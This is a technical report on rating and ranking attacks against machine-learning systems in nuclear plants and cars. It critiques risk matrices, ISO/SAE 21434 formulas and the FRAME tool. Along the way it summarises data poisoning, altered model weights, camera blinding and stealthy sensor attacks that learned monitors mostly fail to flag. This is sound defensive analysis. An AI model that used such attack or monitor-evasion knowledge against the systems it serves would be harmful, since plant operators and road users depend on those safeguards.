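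| Where the attack takes effect | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the car | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| The lens and sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Driving software | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13** | **12** | **13** |

Real-time-data attacks are spread almost evenly over the three levels, so rating them all "high" would be wrong for about two-thirds of them. For example, blinding a camera by shining a bright light into it from several meters away takes standard equipment and little skill, and has a risk value of 4. Another attack feeds altered images into the connection between the sensor and the processor. Its impact is just as serious, but the attacker has to get within 10 centimeters and needs several experts and several pieces of custom-built equipment, so its risk value is 1.

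Most of the difference comes from access. Of the 38 attacks, 32 start in the physical world, for instance with a sticker, a projected image or a laser, and 12 of those are high risk. Five start inside the car's software, and only one is high risk. Kühr and colleagues explain that attacks on the later stages tend to do more harm but are often less feasible, because the attacker may have to break into the software first.

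Knowledge of the model can matter just as much. On the review's point scale, an attack from inside the software gets 10 points for access. If the attack requires an expert with ordinary equipment, the total is 16, which is medium feasibility. If the attacker must also know the model's inner workings, the total rises by 11 points and feasibility becomes very low. This reduces the risk value of an attack with severe impact from 4 to 1.

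The false-reading attack on the nuclear plant is more like the five software attacks than like shining a bright light at a camera, because an attacker can't change the reported position of a feedwater valve from the street. Spirito and Lamb could rate the attack as highly likely because they assumed that the attacker was already connected to the internal network. Rating an attack on a camera on a public road as likely doesn't require that assumption.

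The camera ratings also have weaknesses. Kühr and colleagues left out the time an attack takes because they thought it was misleading for attacks that exploit hardware, so an attack that took a year to develop is not rated lower for it. They judged access by the distance used in the original experiment, but the attack may work from farther away. And because researchers mostly publish attacks that succeed, the even split between low, medium and high ratings is weak evidence of which attacks a car is likely to face.

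Real-time-data attacks belong near the top of the ranking for the car as well as the nuclear plant, wherever the attacker can easily reach the input. The lane-keeping tests by ud din and Ahmed support this placement, since five different attacks on live data in a car's internal network all received the maximum risk value of 5. The camera review offers no evidence for the rest of the nuclear ranking because it covers neither poisoned training data nor altered model files.

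### What moves an attack to another cell

Access affects all three classes of attack, though not always equally. An attacker may reach live data through the controller's network, training data through a database and a model through a file on one computer. In the nuclear study, one person on one network could reach all three. In a plant where an outside supplier trains the models and delivers them as updates, the training data and the model may be exposed at the supplier's office while the live data stay inside the plant. Training-data and model attacks would then move up the ranking relative to real-time-data attacks.

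The choice of method can hide such differences. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 give very low feasibility to every attack path that requires physical access. All the attacks in the nuclear study require it, so those methods would put all three classes in the bottom row and rank them by impact alone. In the standard's example matrix, none of them could then have a risk value above 2 out of 5. The third method, attack potential, can give them different feasibility ratings, but the ratings depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Breier and Hou found that one physical attack with major impact could have a risk value anywhere from 1 to 4.

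Frequent retraining helps an attacker who has altered the training data but hinders one who has altered the model's weights.

| How often the plant retrains | Altered training data | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Has no effect | Last until someone restores the model |
| Once a year | May take a year to have an effect, which then lasts at least a year unless someone notices | Last up to a year |
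| Every night | Has an effect within a day, and again each night until someone cleans the data | Usually last less than a day |

The last cell assumes that the program retrains from scratch. Some programs save time by starting from the existing weights, so part of the attacker's change may survive. Retraining does not directly affect a real-time-data attack.

Redundancy mainly affects impact. A second steam generator or a healthy twin helps only if the attack does not compromise it too. It is more likely to escape a model attack on one twin than an attack on data that several twins share. The tested twins covered only the first steam generator. If a plant also had twins for the second, and they learned from the same database, an attacker could alter both sets of readings in a single intrusion. A backup should lower the impact rating only if the attacker would have to break into a separate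 system to disable it.

Since all these factors vary from plant to plant, a ranking copied from another system is at best a first guess. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated method for ranking attacks on a specific system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, its protections, the harm that different failures would cause, and a particular attacker, such as an employee or a customer, including how easily that attacker could alter the model's live inputs. The software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments on similar systems and ranks the attacks. Shapira and colleagues tested it on six applications, including an email security system, and report that the results agreed well with experts' analysis. For a nuclear digital twin, the success rates would be the least reliable part, because few published experiments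 resemble one.

A different kind of plant could reverse the nuclear plant's ranking. Suppose a factory's sensors cryptographically sign their live readings, so the controller rejects forgeries. The factory retrains its forecaster every night from an office-network database that hundreds of employees can reach, and it has no independent check on the forecasts. Training-data attacks would be highly likely there and could have a high impact. Real-time-data attacks would require someone to break the signatures or tamper with the sensors, and would probably fall to the bottom row of the matrix.

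## Turning ratings into a ranked list

A risk matrix places each attack in a cell according to its likelihood and impact ratings. To decide which attack to deal with first, a team needs a rule for ordering the cells. Common rules range from coloring the cells to multiplying numbers, and different rules can produce different lists from the same ratings.

### Colors and lookup tables

Ranking attacks by color gives the coarsest order. The bicycle grid has three colors, so it would sort the 18 attacks in the 2023 nuclear study into at most three groups, with no order inside a group. That is enough to decide which attacks to discuss, but it doesn't help a manager with five red attacks and money for one repair choose which one to fix.

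A lookup table has a number in each cell. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the example table from ISO/SAE 21434, which turns attack feasibility and impact (here, harm to road users) into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
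|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Major** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Moderate** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Negligible** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is symmetric in harm and feasibility, except that severe harm with very low feasibility gets a 2, while negligible harm with high feasibility gets a 1. Ties are common because the 16 cells share five values, and six of the cells contain a 1.

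The standard's worked example is a car's headlamp system. In one attack, a false command switches the lamps off at night, and the car may hit a tree. This attack has medium feasibility and severe impact, so its risk value is 4. Another attack floods the car's network with messages so that the automatic high beam stops working. It has low feasibility and moderate impact, so its risk value is 2.

In *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) analyzed the headlamp system from a draft of the standard and also arrived at 4 and 2, but from different ratings. They gave the switch-off attack high feasibility and major impact. The two analyses disagree on both axes even though both score the attack 4, and someone who sees only that score can't tell whether the analysts were more worried about how easy the attack is or how much harm it does.

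Their "high" feasibility rating was also borderline. They estimated that the hardest parts of the attack would take an expert 14 days and require restricted information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access. Using the published standard's example point values, these estimates total 13, the maximum for a high rating. One more point would lower the feasibility to medium and make the risk value 3.

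Marques and colleagues used their own table and rated the switch-off attack 3 instead of 4. This difference could affect whether the attack is tested, because the procedure in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* sends only threats with a risk level above 3 to penetration testing, in which testers try to carry out the attack.

Marques and colleagues attribute the difference to how they rate feasibility. But they also gave the attack the second-highest impact level, while the standard's example uses the highest. With the highest level, their table would also have produced a 4.

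Their feasibility score has a larger problem. It adds points for an attack's likelihood to points for the skill it requires, and a higher total is supposed to mean an easier attack. As printed, though, high skill adds 5 points and low skill adds only 1. Reversing the skill points leaves the switch-off attack at 3 but raises the flooding attack from 2 to 3, so the two would tie.

### Multiplying the ranks

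Many teams number the levels on each axis and multiply them. On a three-by-three grid, the products are:

| Likelihood | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High (3)** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Medium (2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Low (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The nine cells contain only six different scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. At least three of the eighteen attacks must therefore have the same score.

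The nuclear study would produce even more ties, because Spirito and Lamb gave every attack in a class the same likelihood. All six real-time-data attacks are in the top row, for example, so they can have only three different scores. Attacks that need different defenses can also tie. A real-time-data attack with medium impact scores 6 (3 × 2), and so does a training-data attack with high impact (2 × 3).

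A finer grid produces fewer ties but doesn't eliminate them. Five levels on each axis give 14 different products, still too few for 18 attacks. Six levels give 18, so the attacks would all have different scores only if each product were the score of exactly one attack.

*Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments* (Fowler and Maple, 2022) describes a five-level version that sorts the products into named bands. Scores of 20 to 25 are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and 2 to 5 low. The bands are easier to explain to managers than a raw score, but they tie scores that the multiplication had separated, such as 12 and 16.

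The products look like measurements, but the levels behind them are only ordinal.

### The formula in the automotive standard

ISO/SAE 21434 lets teams use a formula in place of a table. Its example is:

*R = 1 + I × F*

In the formula R = 1 + I × F, R is the risk value, I is a number for impact and F is a number for attack feasibility. Adding 1 makes the lowest risk value 1, which occurs when either number is zero. The calculations here use 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the four levels on each axis. These values reproduce the published results of the lane-keeping study below. A severe attack with high feasibility gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and a major attack with medium feasibility gets 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25.

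With these numbers, the formula gives seven possible values, while the table gives five. If a team rounds the formula's values down, they match the table in every cell but one. A severe attack with very low feasibility gets a 2 from the table but a 1 from the formula, because the formula multiplies its impact by zero.

That cell matters for a power plant. Stuxnet and the nuclear training-data attack by an attacker starting outside were both rated very low feasibility, so the formula would rank them level with a harmless prank. A team that uses the formula should check whether any severe attacks rank at the bottom.

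Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them prevents a single zero rating from making the whole score zero. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) uses weighted sums to score how well an organization protects its models. But if a team ranked attacks this way with equal weights, an attack with a severe impact would get a middling score even if nobody could carry it out.

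### Separating tied attacks

Some ties exist only because the levels are coarse. On the attack-potential scale, totals of 14 and 19 points are both medium, while 13 is high. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) addresses this by letting an attack belong partly to two levels. In an invented example, an attack with 13 points might count as 60 percent high and 40 percent medium.

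The analyst then writes rules in words, such as "if feasibility is high and impact is major, then risk is high". Each rule applies only to the degree that its least true condition holds, and software combines the results into one number on a continuous scale. In a case study from ISO/SAE 21434, Merola and colleagues got results in line with the usual method and also got a measure of the spread around each value.

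This works only if the analyst has finer information to enter. Two attacks that a team recorded only as "medium" will still tie. Someone also has to decide where the levels overlap and by how much, and this is another judgment that can change the order.

A ranking can also use a fact that the ratings left out. Fowler and Maple suggest counting how many vehicles an attack could affect. In June 2021, the UK had about 1.5 million licensed Ford Fiestas and about 6,100 Tesla Model Xs. On their example scale, a weakness shared by every Fiesta would be rated severe, and one shared by every Model X would be rated negligible. A company with several plants could likewise give priority to an attack that works on a digital twin used by all of its plants.

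### The lane-keeping study

A tie can also hide an important difference. In ud din and Ahmed's November 2026 study of a simulated car, five attacks received the maximum risk value of 5, but the car's monitors caught four of them and missed the other almost completely.

The car had a conventional steering controller, which estimated the car's position with a Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with noisy measurements, and steered by a fixed rule. The machine learning was in the monitors. Five of the seven were neural networks trained to recognize normal traffic on the car's internal network. The study is therefore better evidence about learned monitors than about learned controllers.

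Ud din and Ahmed trained the detectors on two driving maneuvers and ran the attacks during a third, a single lane change, which was also new to the attacker. Each run lasted 12 seconds, and the attack started 2.4 seconds in. The attacker altered only the reported distance from the center of the lane. They averaged the results of three runs and set every monitor to raise false alarms on 1 percent of normal samples.

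The comparison covered seven attacks, including the two stealthy ones that push the car about 1.25 meters off course. The stealthy attack that uses no design knowledge kept the car outside the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack.

| Attack on the reported position | Attack-potential points | Furthest off course | Highest alarm rate | Risk value | Detection-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
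| Stealthy, without design knowledge | 8 | 1.27 m | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design knowledge | 21 | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Frozen reading | 1 | 63.95 m | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Old readings repeated | 8 | 23.17 m | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 1 | 24.88 m | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Blocked reading | 1 | 1.02 m | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1 | 0.16 m | 32.4% | 1 | 1.00 |

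The five attacks with a risk value of 5 all combine high feasibility with severe impact. Impact here means the physical effect of leaving the lane, which ud din and Ahmed rated severe if it lasted at least a second. Going 1.02 meters off course therefore gets the same impact rating as going 64 meters off. The blocked reading barely qualified because it kept the car outside the lane for 1.02 seconds. If that time had been a few hundredths of a second shorter, its impact would have been major and its risk value 4.

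The severe rating is also questionable. The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kilograms and traveled at about 20 kilometers per hour, so leaving the lane might not injure anyone. The same departure at highway speed could easily kill someone.

### Adjusting risk for detection

To separate the tied attacks, ud din and Ahmed added a factor to the standard's formula:

*adjusted risk = 1 + I × F × E*

E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag, or 1 minus its alarm rate. For the repeated readings, E is 1 − 0.792 = 0.208 and the adjusted risk is 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.208 = 1.83. For the stealthy attack without design knowledge, E is 0.976, which leaves the risk close to 5.

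The adjustment also changes the order, moving the stealthy attack that uses design knowledge from two points below the four attacks that the monitors caught to above all of them. The adjusted list is more useful than the original for a manufacturer deciding where it needs a new detector.

The adjusted risk is less useful for ranking harm, because an alarm alone doesn't return the car to its lane. Ud din and Ahmed didn't simulate any response to the alarms, so the frozen reading took the car 64 meters off course even though the best monitor flagged two-thirds of the samples. That attack did far more physical damage in the simulation than the stealthy one, but its adjusted risk is less than half the stealthy attack's.

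A fairer adjustment would give credit only for alarms that lead to action:

*adjusted risk = 1 + I × F × (1 − chance that a response prevents the harm)*

With no response, the chance is zero and all five attacks return to 5. If the driver or the car instead prevented the harm after one alarm in four, the blocked reading would get 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4.0, compared with 1.00 in the study. Car safety engineers already make a similar judgment. Merola and colleagues explain that the safety standard ISO 26262 includes "controllability", the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time.

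The alarm rate is also a doubtful measure of detection. It gives the share of samples that a monitor flags, but a defender needs to know whether the monitor detects the attack at all. The car took a sample every millisecond, so the frozen reading set off thousands of alarms in 9.6 seconds. Almost any security team would count that attack as detected, but the formula scores it as one-third undetected.

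The result also depends on which monitors the car has. None of the five neural networks detected the blocked reading, because they had no input to process. A simple monitor that checks whether messages are still arriving detected it every time. Without that monitor, the adjusted risk of the blocked reading would rise from 1 to about 5.

Some attacks do harm by triggering a false alarm, as with the false valve reading in the nuclear study. If a team treated the plant's fault detector as its monitor, the formula would lower the attack's risk value because the attack had succeeded in setting off the alarm. It is safer to record detection in a separate column and change the risk value only when the team can name who or what will respond, and how quickly.

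### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME, the automated method that Shapira and colleagues published in 2025, avoids most ties by scoring attacks from 0 to 10 with several decimal places. The calculation starts from the owner's questionnaire answers. The example below shows how it works for an invented attack on the live inputs of a factory's forecasting model.

The software first works out feasibility. Each condition that the attack depends on has a score from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies them:

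*raw feasibility = score of condition 1 × score of condition 2 × …*

If the attacker's access to the live inputs scores 0.8 and the weakness of the input checks scores 0.5, the raw feasibility is 0.40. An attack with many conditions tends to get a very small product, so the software takes logarithms and stretches the results to run from 0 for the least feasible attack on the list to 1 for the most feasible:

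*scaled feasibility = (log of this attack − lowest log) ÷ (highest log − lowest log)*

This is called min-max scaling. If raw feasibilities on the list run from 0.0001 to 1, the example's 0.40 becomes about 0.90.

Next, the software estimates a success rate from published experiments. It first looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If there are none, it loosens the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if attacks in the closer matches succeeded 70 percent of the time and have a weight of 2, while those in the looser matches succeeded 40 percent of the time and have a weight of 1, the estimate is (2 × 70 + 1 × 40) ÷ 3 = 60 percent.

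These estimates are limited by the quality of the records, which Shapira and colleagues extracted from papers using a language model. A manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56 percent of the publications.

The likelihood is the scaled feasibility times the success rate, or 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 for the example. Some attacks also have a physical version, such as tampering with the sensor itself. The software combines the two likelihoods into the chance that at least one version succeeds. If the physical version has a likelihood of 0.20, the overall likelihood is 1 − (0.46 × 0.80) = 0.632.

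Finally, the software multiplies the overall likelihood by impact and by 10. Impact comes from the owner's answers about how much harm different failures would do, not from measurements of model error, physical effects or losses. With an impact of 0.7, the example scores 0.632 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.4. The software sets the score to zero if the attack needs something this attacker can't have, such as access to the model's confidence scores.

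### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems: a model that scores product reviews, a malware filter for email, a controller for mobile-network traffic, an image-quality ranker, a controller for satellite beams, and a classifier of product relevance. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questionnaire. The software ranked the attacks, and the same people said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the greatest risks.

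For the review system, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.984, was to submit variations of a review and watch which ones the site displayed more prominently. Training a substitute model and using it to write misleading reviews came second, at 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682.

Three experts on attacks against machine learning also judged the results. Across the six systems, they gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. They also rated the scores given to individual attacks, with averages of 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

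This support is limited because the experts judged rankings they had already seen, and agreeing that a plausible list is right is easier than producing the same list independently. They also discussed each system and filled in one questionnaire as a group, so the results don't show how much they differed. The test suggests that informed people find FRAME's lists reasonable, but it doesn't show that the experts would have ranked the attacks in the same order themselves.

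The inputs are too coarse to support differences as small as the one between 2.737 and 2.682, because the owners answered many of the questions on five-level scales and the literature supplied only rough success rates. A team could reasonably treat the last three attacks on the review system as tied.

### Three faults in the calculation

The impact formula, as printed, works backward. Shapira and colleagues write that impact should rise with both the number of harms and their severity, but they give this formula:

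*impact = (1 − severity of harm 1) × (1 − severity of harm 2) × …*

A single harm with a severity of 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1, while one with a severity of 0.1 gets 0.9. A harm with the maximum severity of 1 would reduce the whole risk score to zero. The intended formula is probably 1 minus this product, which would give two harms with severities of 0.9 and 0.5 a combined impact of 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

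The software may be correct, since the attacks that most worried the review system's owners ranked highest. But a tool built from the printed formula would rank harmless attacks above dangerous ones.

The min-max scaling causes a different problem, because each attack's score depends on which other attacks are on the list. In this invented example, all four attacks are purely digital:

| Attack | Raw feasibility | Success rate × impact | Score with D on the list | Score without D |
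|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| **C** | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **D** | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0 | (removed) |

With D on the list, the scale covers four powers of ten. B is one power of ten below the top, so its scaled feasibility is 0.75 and it ranks above A. Removing D shrinks the scale to two powers of ten, which lowers B's scaled feasibility to 0.5 and puts A first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A team tidying its list would have seen no reason to keep D, because its score was zero.

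Blocking D has the opposite effect from deleting it. The software adds a tiny number to each raw feasibility because zero has no logarithm. If that number is one in a million, making D impossible stretches the scale to six powers of ten and raises B's score from 4.5 to 5.0. Fixing one weakness would therefore raise a plant's rated risk from another. Setting the ends of the scale in advance, and keeping them when the list changes, would solve both problems.

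The third fault concerns adversarial retraining, in which engineers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. (Routine retraining to correct drift is a different process.) After this defense, Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's old score by its success rate against retrained models. In their example, a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30 percent give an updated score of 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8.

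But the 6.0 already includes the attack's original success rate, so the calculation counts success twice. The new rate should replace the old one:

*new score = old score × new success rate ÷ old success rate*

If the attack originally succeeded 60 percent of the time, the score should be 6.0 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 3.0. The printed method would also cut an attack's score by 70 percent if it succeeded 30 percent of the time both before and after retraining, even though the defense had no effect.

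The error may have changed the published ranking for the review system. After retraining, Shapira and colleagues lowered the top attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795, which moved it from first place to fourth. A purely digital attack can score 5.984 only if its original success rate was at least about 60 percent, so the corrected score is between 1.8 and 3.0. At the upper end of that range, the attack would still rank first, ahead of the slowdown attack at 2.849.

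## Ranking errors that the matrix itself produces

A risk matrix can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger even if the team has rated both correctly on each axis. This error, called rank reversal, happens because a few cells represent a continuous range of likelihoods and impacts. In the standard analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out what a grid must look like to avoid the worst of these errors.

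In this section's examples, likelihood is a probability from 0 to 1, and impact is a loss as a fraction of the worst possible loss, so it also runs from 0 to 1. Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. The levels low, medium and high divide each axis into thirds.

### Three conditions for a consistent grid

*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains the conditions and sketches the proofs.

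The first condition is weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Risk is the product of likelihood and impact, so points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downward. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve through the middle of a shared edge would cross it, and some points in the green cell above the curve would have a higher risk than some points in the red cell below it.

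Betweenness, the second condition, prevents small changes in likelihood or impact from causing large jumps in the rating. If likelihood and impact both rise along a straight line from a green cell to a red one, the line must pass through a cell of another color. A two-by-two grid can't meet this condition because its lowest and highest cells touch at the center.

The third condition, consistent coloring, is that equal risks should have the same color. No grid can fully meet it, because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight, so Cox requires it only for red and green cells. A cell should be green if it contains risks as small as those in green cells and none as large as those in red cells. The reverse holds for red. Cells that contain both small and large risks by this test, or that separate red from green, get the color in between.

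Only one three-color scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. The numbers show the range of risks in each cell.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Green, 0–0.33 | Yellow, 0.22–0.67 | Red, 0.44–1 |
| **Medium** | Green, 0–0.22 | Yellow, 0.11–0.44 | Yellow, 0.22–0.67 |
| **Low** | Green, 0–0.11 | Green, 0–0.22 | Green, 0–0.33 |

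A medium-likelihood, high-impact cell therefore can't be red. Spirito and Lamb colored that cell red in their matrix for the hand-tuned nuclear twins, and it is also red in the bicycle grid, so both matrices break at least one condition.

The bicycle grid barely satisfies weak consistency, since its smallest red risk, 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22, equals its largest green risk. It passes because the low-likelihood, high-impact cell is yellow. If that cell were green, it would contain risks up to 0.33, while the red cell directly above it contains risks as small as 0.22.

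The matrix fails the betweenness condition at the two corners where a green cell touches a red one diagonally. A risk with likelihood 0.33 and impact 0.66 is green, but raising each figure by 0.01 makes it red. Analysts can seldom estimate either figure to within 0.01, so a trivial disagreement could move an attack from the lowest priority to the highest.

In return, the bicycle grid separates more pairs of risks into red and green. If risks were spread evenly over the square, 22 percent of random pairs would have one red and one green risk, and the grid would order all of those correctly. The scheme that meets all three conditions has only one red cell, so the share falls to 12 percent. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare under 10 percent of pairs. A team could reasonably keep the bicycle grid and recheck any risk near the two bad corners.

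### A rank reversal, worked through

On the bicycle grid, an attack with a likelihood of 0.35 (medium) and an impact of 0.68 (high) is red. An attack with 0.65 (medium) on both axes is yellow.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Cell | Rank product | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.35 | 0.68 | Red | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.238 |
| **Second** | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yellow | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.4225 |

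The second risk is nearly 1.8 times as large as the first, but both the colors and the multiplied ranks put it lower. This happens because the first attack is rated high impact even though it barely crosses the threshold, while the second attack's ratings don't reflect that it is almost at the top of both its levels.

Recoloring the grid to meet the three conditions makes both attacks yellow, which turns the error into a tie. Other reversals remain, because the conditions prevent reversals only between red and green cells. For example, an attack with likelihood and impact both at 0.34 is yellow with a risk of 0.116, while an attack with likelihood 0.33 and impact 0.99 is green even though its risk is 0.327, almost three times as large.

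Reversals between yellow and red can be larger in practice. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended matrices. In one example, a 5 percent chance of losing $250 million, an expected loss of $12.5 million, falls in a yellow cell, while the red cells contain expected losses from $0.45 million to $11.25 million. Eight of the 30 papers used a matrix with this kind of structure.

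### When the worst attacks are the least likely

Cox's most damaging example is a two-by-two grid with the axes cut at 0.5. Low likelihood with low impact is rated low, high with high is rated high, and the other two cells are medium. Suppose that the more harm a risk does, the less likely it is, according to:

*likelihood = 0.75 − impact*

No risk on the line can be high on both axes, because its likelihood and impact add up to only 0.75. A risk is rated low when both figures are between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a product between 0.125 and 0.141. Any other risk on the line is rated medium, with one figure above 0.5, the other below 0.25, and a product under 0.125. Every risk rated low is therefore larger than every risk rated medium. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would always give the wrong answer, which is worse than picking at random and being right half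 the time.

Three invented attacks on a plant show what this would mean for a budget:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude false reading that causes a brief interruption | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Altered training data that causes a long outage | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| False readings combined with disabled safety systems | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

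The matrix would send money to the first and third attacks before the second, which is larger than the other two combined.

Attacks on machine learning fit this pattern when doing more harm takes more knowledge or more steps. In the nuclear study, for example, an attacker would also have to attack the safety systems to overheat the fuel. Kühr and colleagues saw the same tendency in attacks on car cameras.

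But knowledge doesn't always increase harm. In ud din and Ahmed's tests, the stealthy attacker gained no extra distance from knowing the car's design. Spirito and Lamb's ratings even show the opposite pattern, with real-time-data attacks at or near the top on both axes.

Defenses can also create a negative relation between likelihood and harm. A plant that deals first with the attacks that are both likely and harmful is left with attacks that are likely but minor, or harmful but unlikely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, make this argument about public health, where risk management has made many of the most serious hazards rare. A well-run plant may therefore have more reason to distrust its matrix than a poorly run plant does.

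### A test on real data

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in data on infections carried by donated blood in Canada between 1987 and 1996. The data covered 12 infections or types of contamination, from Epstein-Barr virus, which 90 percent of donors carried, to HIV, at one in a million. They scored the severity of each as a power of ten from 10 to 100,000, based on complications, deaths and available treatment. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

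Despite this strong negative relation, the matrix ordered the real infections sensibly. Epstein-Barr virus was yellow with a calculated risk of 90, and the green infections all had risks of 3 or less. The researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four artificial infections to produce an error. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was green.

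This is moderately reassuring, but the test was an easy one. The real data contained nothing in the two highest risk categories, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgments. The result still shows that a negative correlation alone isn't enough to make a matrix worse than chance, since the shape of the relation and the coloring of the grid also affect how well it ranks risks.

The scheme that meets all three conditions ranks the straight-line example correctly. With likelihood equal to 0.75 minus impact, the yellow risks are all between 0.139 and 0.141 and the green ones are all below 0.139. But the scheme colors about nine-tenths of the line green, which gives a manager little information. The ranking error also returns when the relation is curved. Suppose the frequent nuisances have likelihood 0.95 and impact 0.30, the middling attacks have 0.40 on both axes, and the rare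 disasters have likelihood 0.30 and impact 0.95. The scheme colors the middling attacks yellow and the other two groups green, even though the middling attacks have a risk of only 0.16 and the others have a risk of 0.285.

A team can't know which case applies without the numbers it was using the matrix to avoid, but it can check where its attacks fall. If most are in the top-left and bottom-right of the grid, with few in the other two corners, the team has little reason to trust the ranking between colors.

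### Range compression

Range compression means giving the same rating to very different risks. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes a drilling matrix whose top loss category starts at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly what the Macondo oil-well blowout cost BP, falls in the same category as a $20 million loss, although it is 2,500 times as large. Compression also occurs at the bottom of a scale. The green cells in the blood-infection matrix contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

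Compression becomes a rank reversal when the discarded difference is larger than the one the matrix keeps. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated under a 1990s edition of the US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The ounce counts as negligible severity and gets a medium risk level, while the ten pounds count as marginal or critical and get a high one. But the small leak adds up:

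*1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds a week*

That is more than five times the ten pounds from the other leak. The small leak happens 840 times as often, but the matrix doesn't reflect this because its top frequency category has no upper limit.

An open-ended severity category can cause the opposite error. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a liter of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 liters every six months. On his scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, a product of 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, a product of 4. The car therefore ranks higher although it leaks less. Krisper puts its leakage at about 100 liters a year, half the plane's 200, but half a liter a week is only 26 liters a year, so the ranking error is worse than he suggests.

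A risk matrix can rank one attack on a control system above another that loses more money over a year. If a plant sells $1.2 million of electricity a day, an attack that stops output for ten minutes loses about $8,300, which would be a low financial impact on almost any scale. If the attack succeeds every day for a year, the total is about $3 million. An attack that shuts the plant for one day a year costs $1.2 million and would probably get a higher impact rating. If "high likelihood" covers everything from once a year upward, both attacks get the same likelihood rating, and the matrix ranks the single shutdown first. Rating the total loss over a fixed period, instead of the loss per event, removes this error.

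People may compress the scale further by avoiding its ends. Thomas and colleagues found six oil-industry papers with enough detail to check this, and in those papers 83 percent of the probability scores and 52 percent of the consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. If analysts used every level of a five-level scale equally, the middle three would contain 60 percent of the scores, so only the probability scores suggest a preference for the middle. Even that evidence is uncertain, because most of the hazards may have had middling probabilities.

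### Arithmetic on ranks

Multiplied ranks are easy to misread as amounts. A guest post on the site of Wolters Kluwer, a business-information company, gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance. The cell numbers in the guidance's sample matrix imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but the ratings don't support that ratio.

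When a risk matrix multiplies likelihood by impact, the ranking can depend on which numbers label the levels. With the labels 1, 2 and 3, an attack that is medium on both axes scores 4 and ranks above one with high likelihood and low impact, which scores 3. The labels 1, 3 and 10 keep the levels in the same order, but the first attack then scores 9 and the second scores 10, so their ranking reverses.

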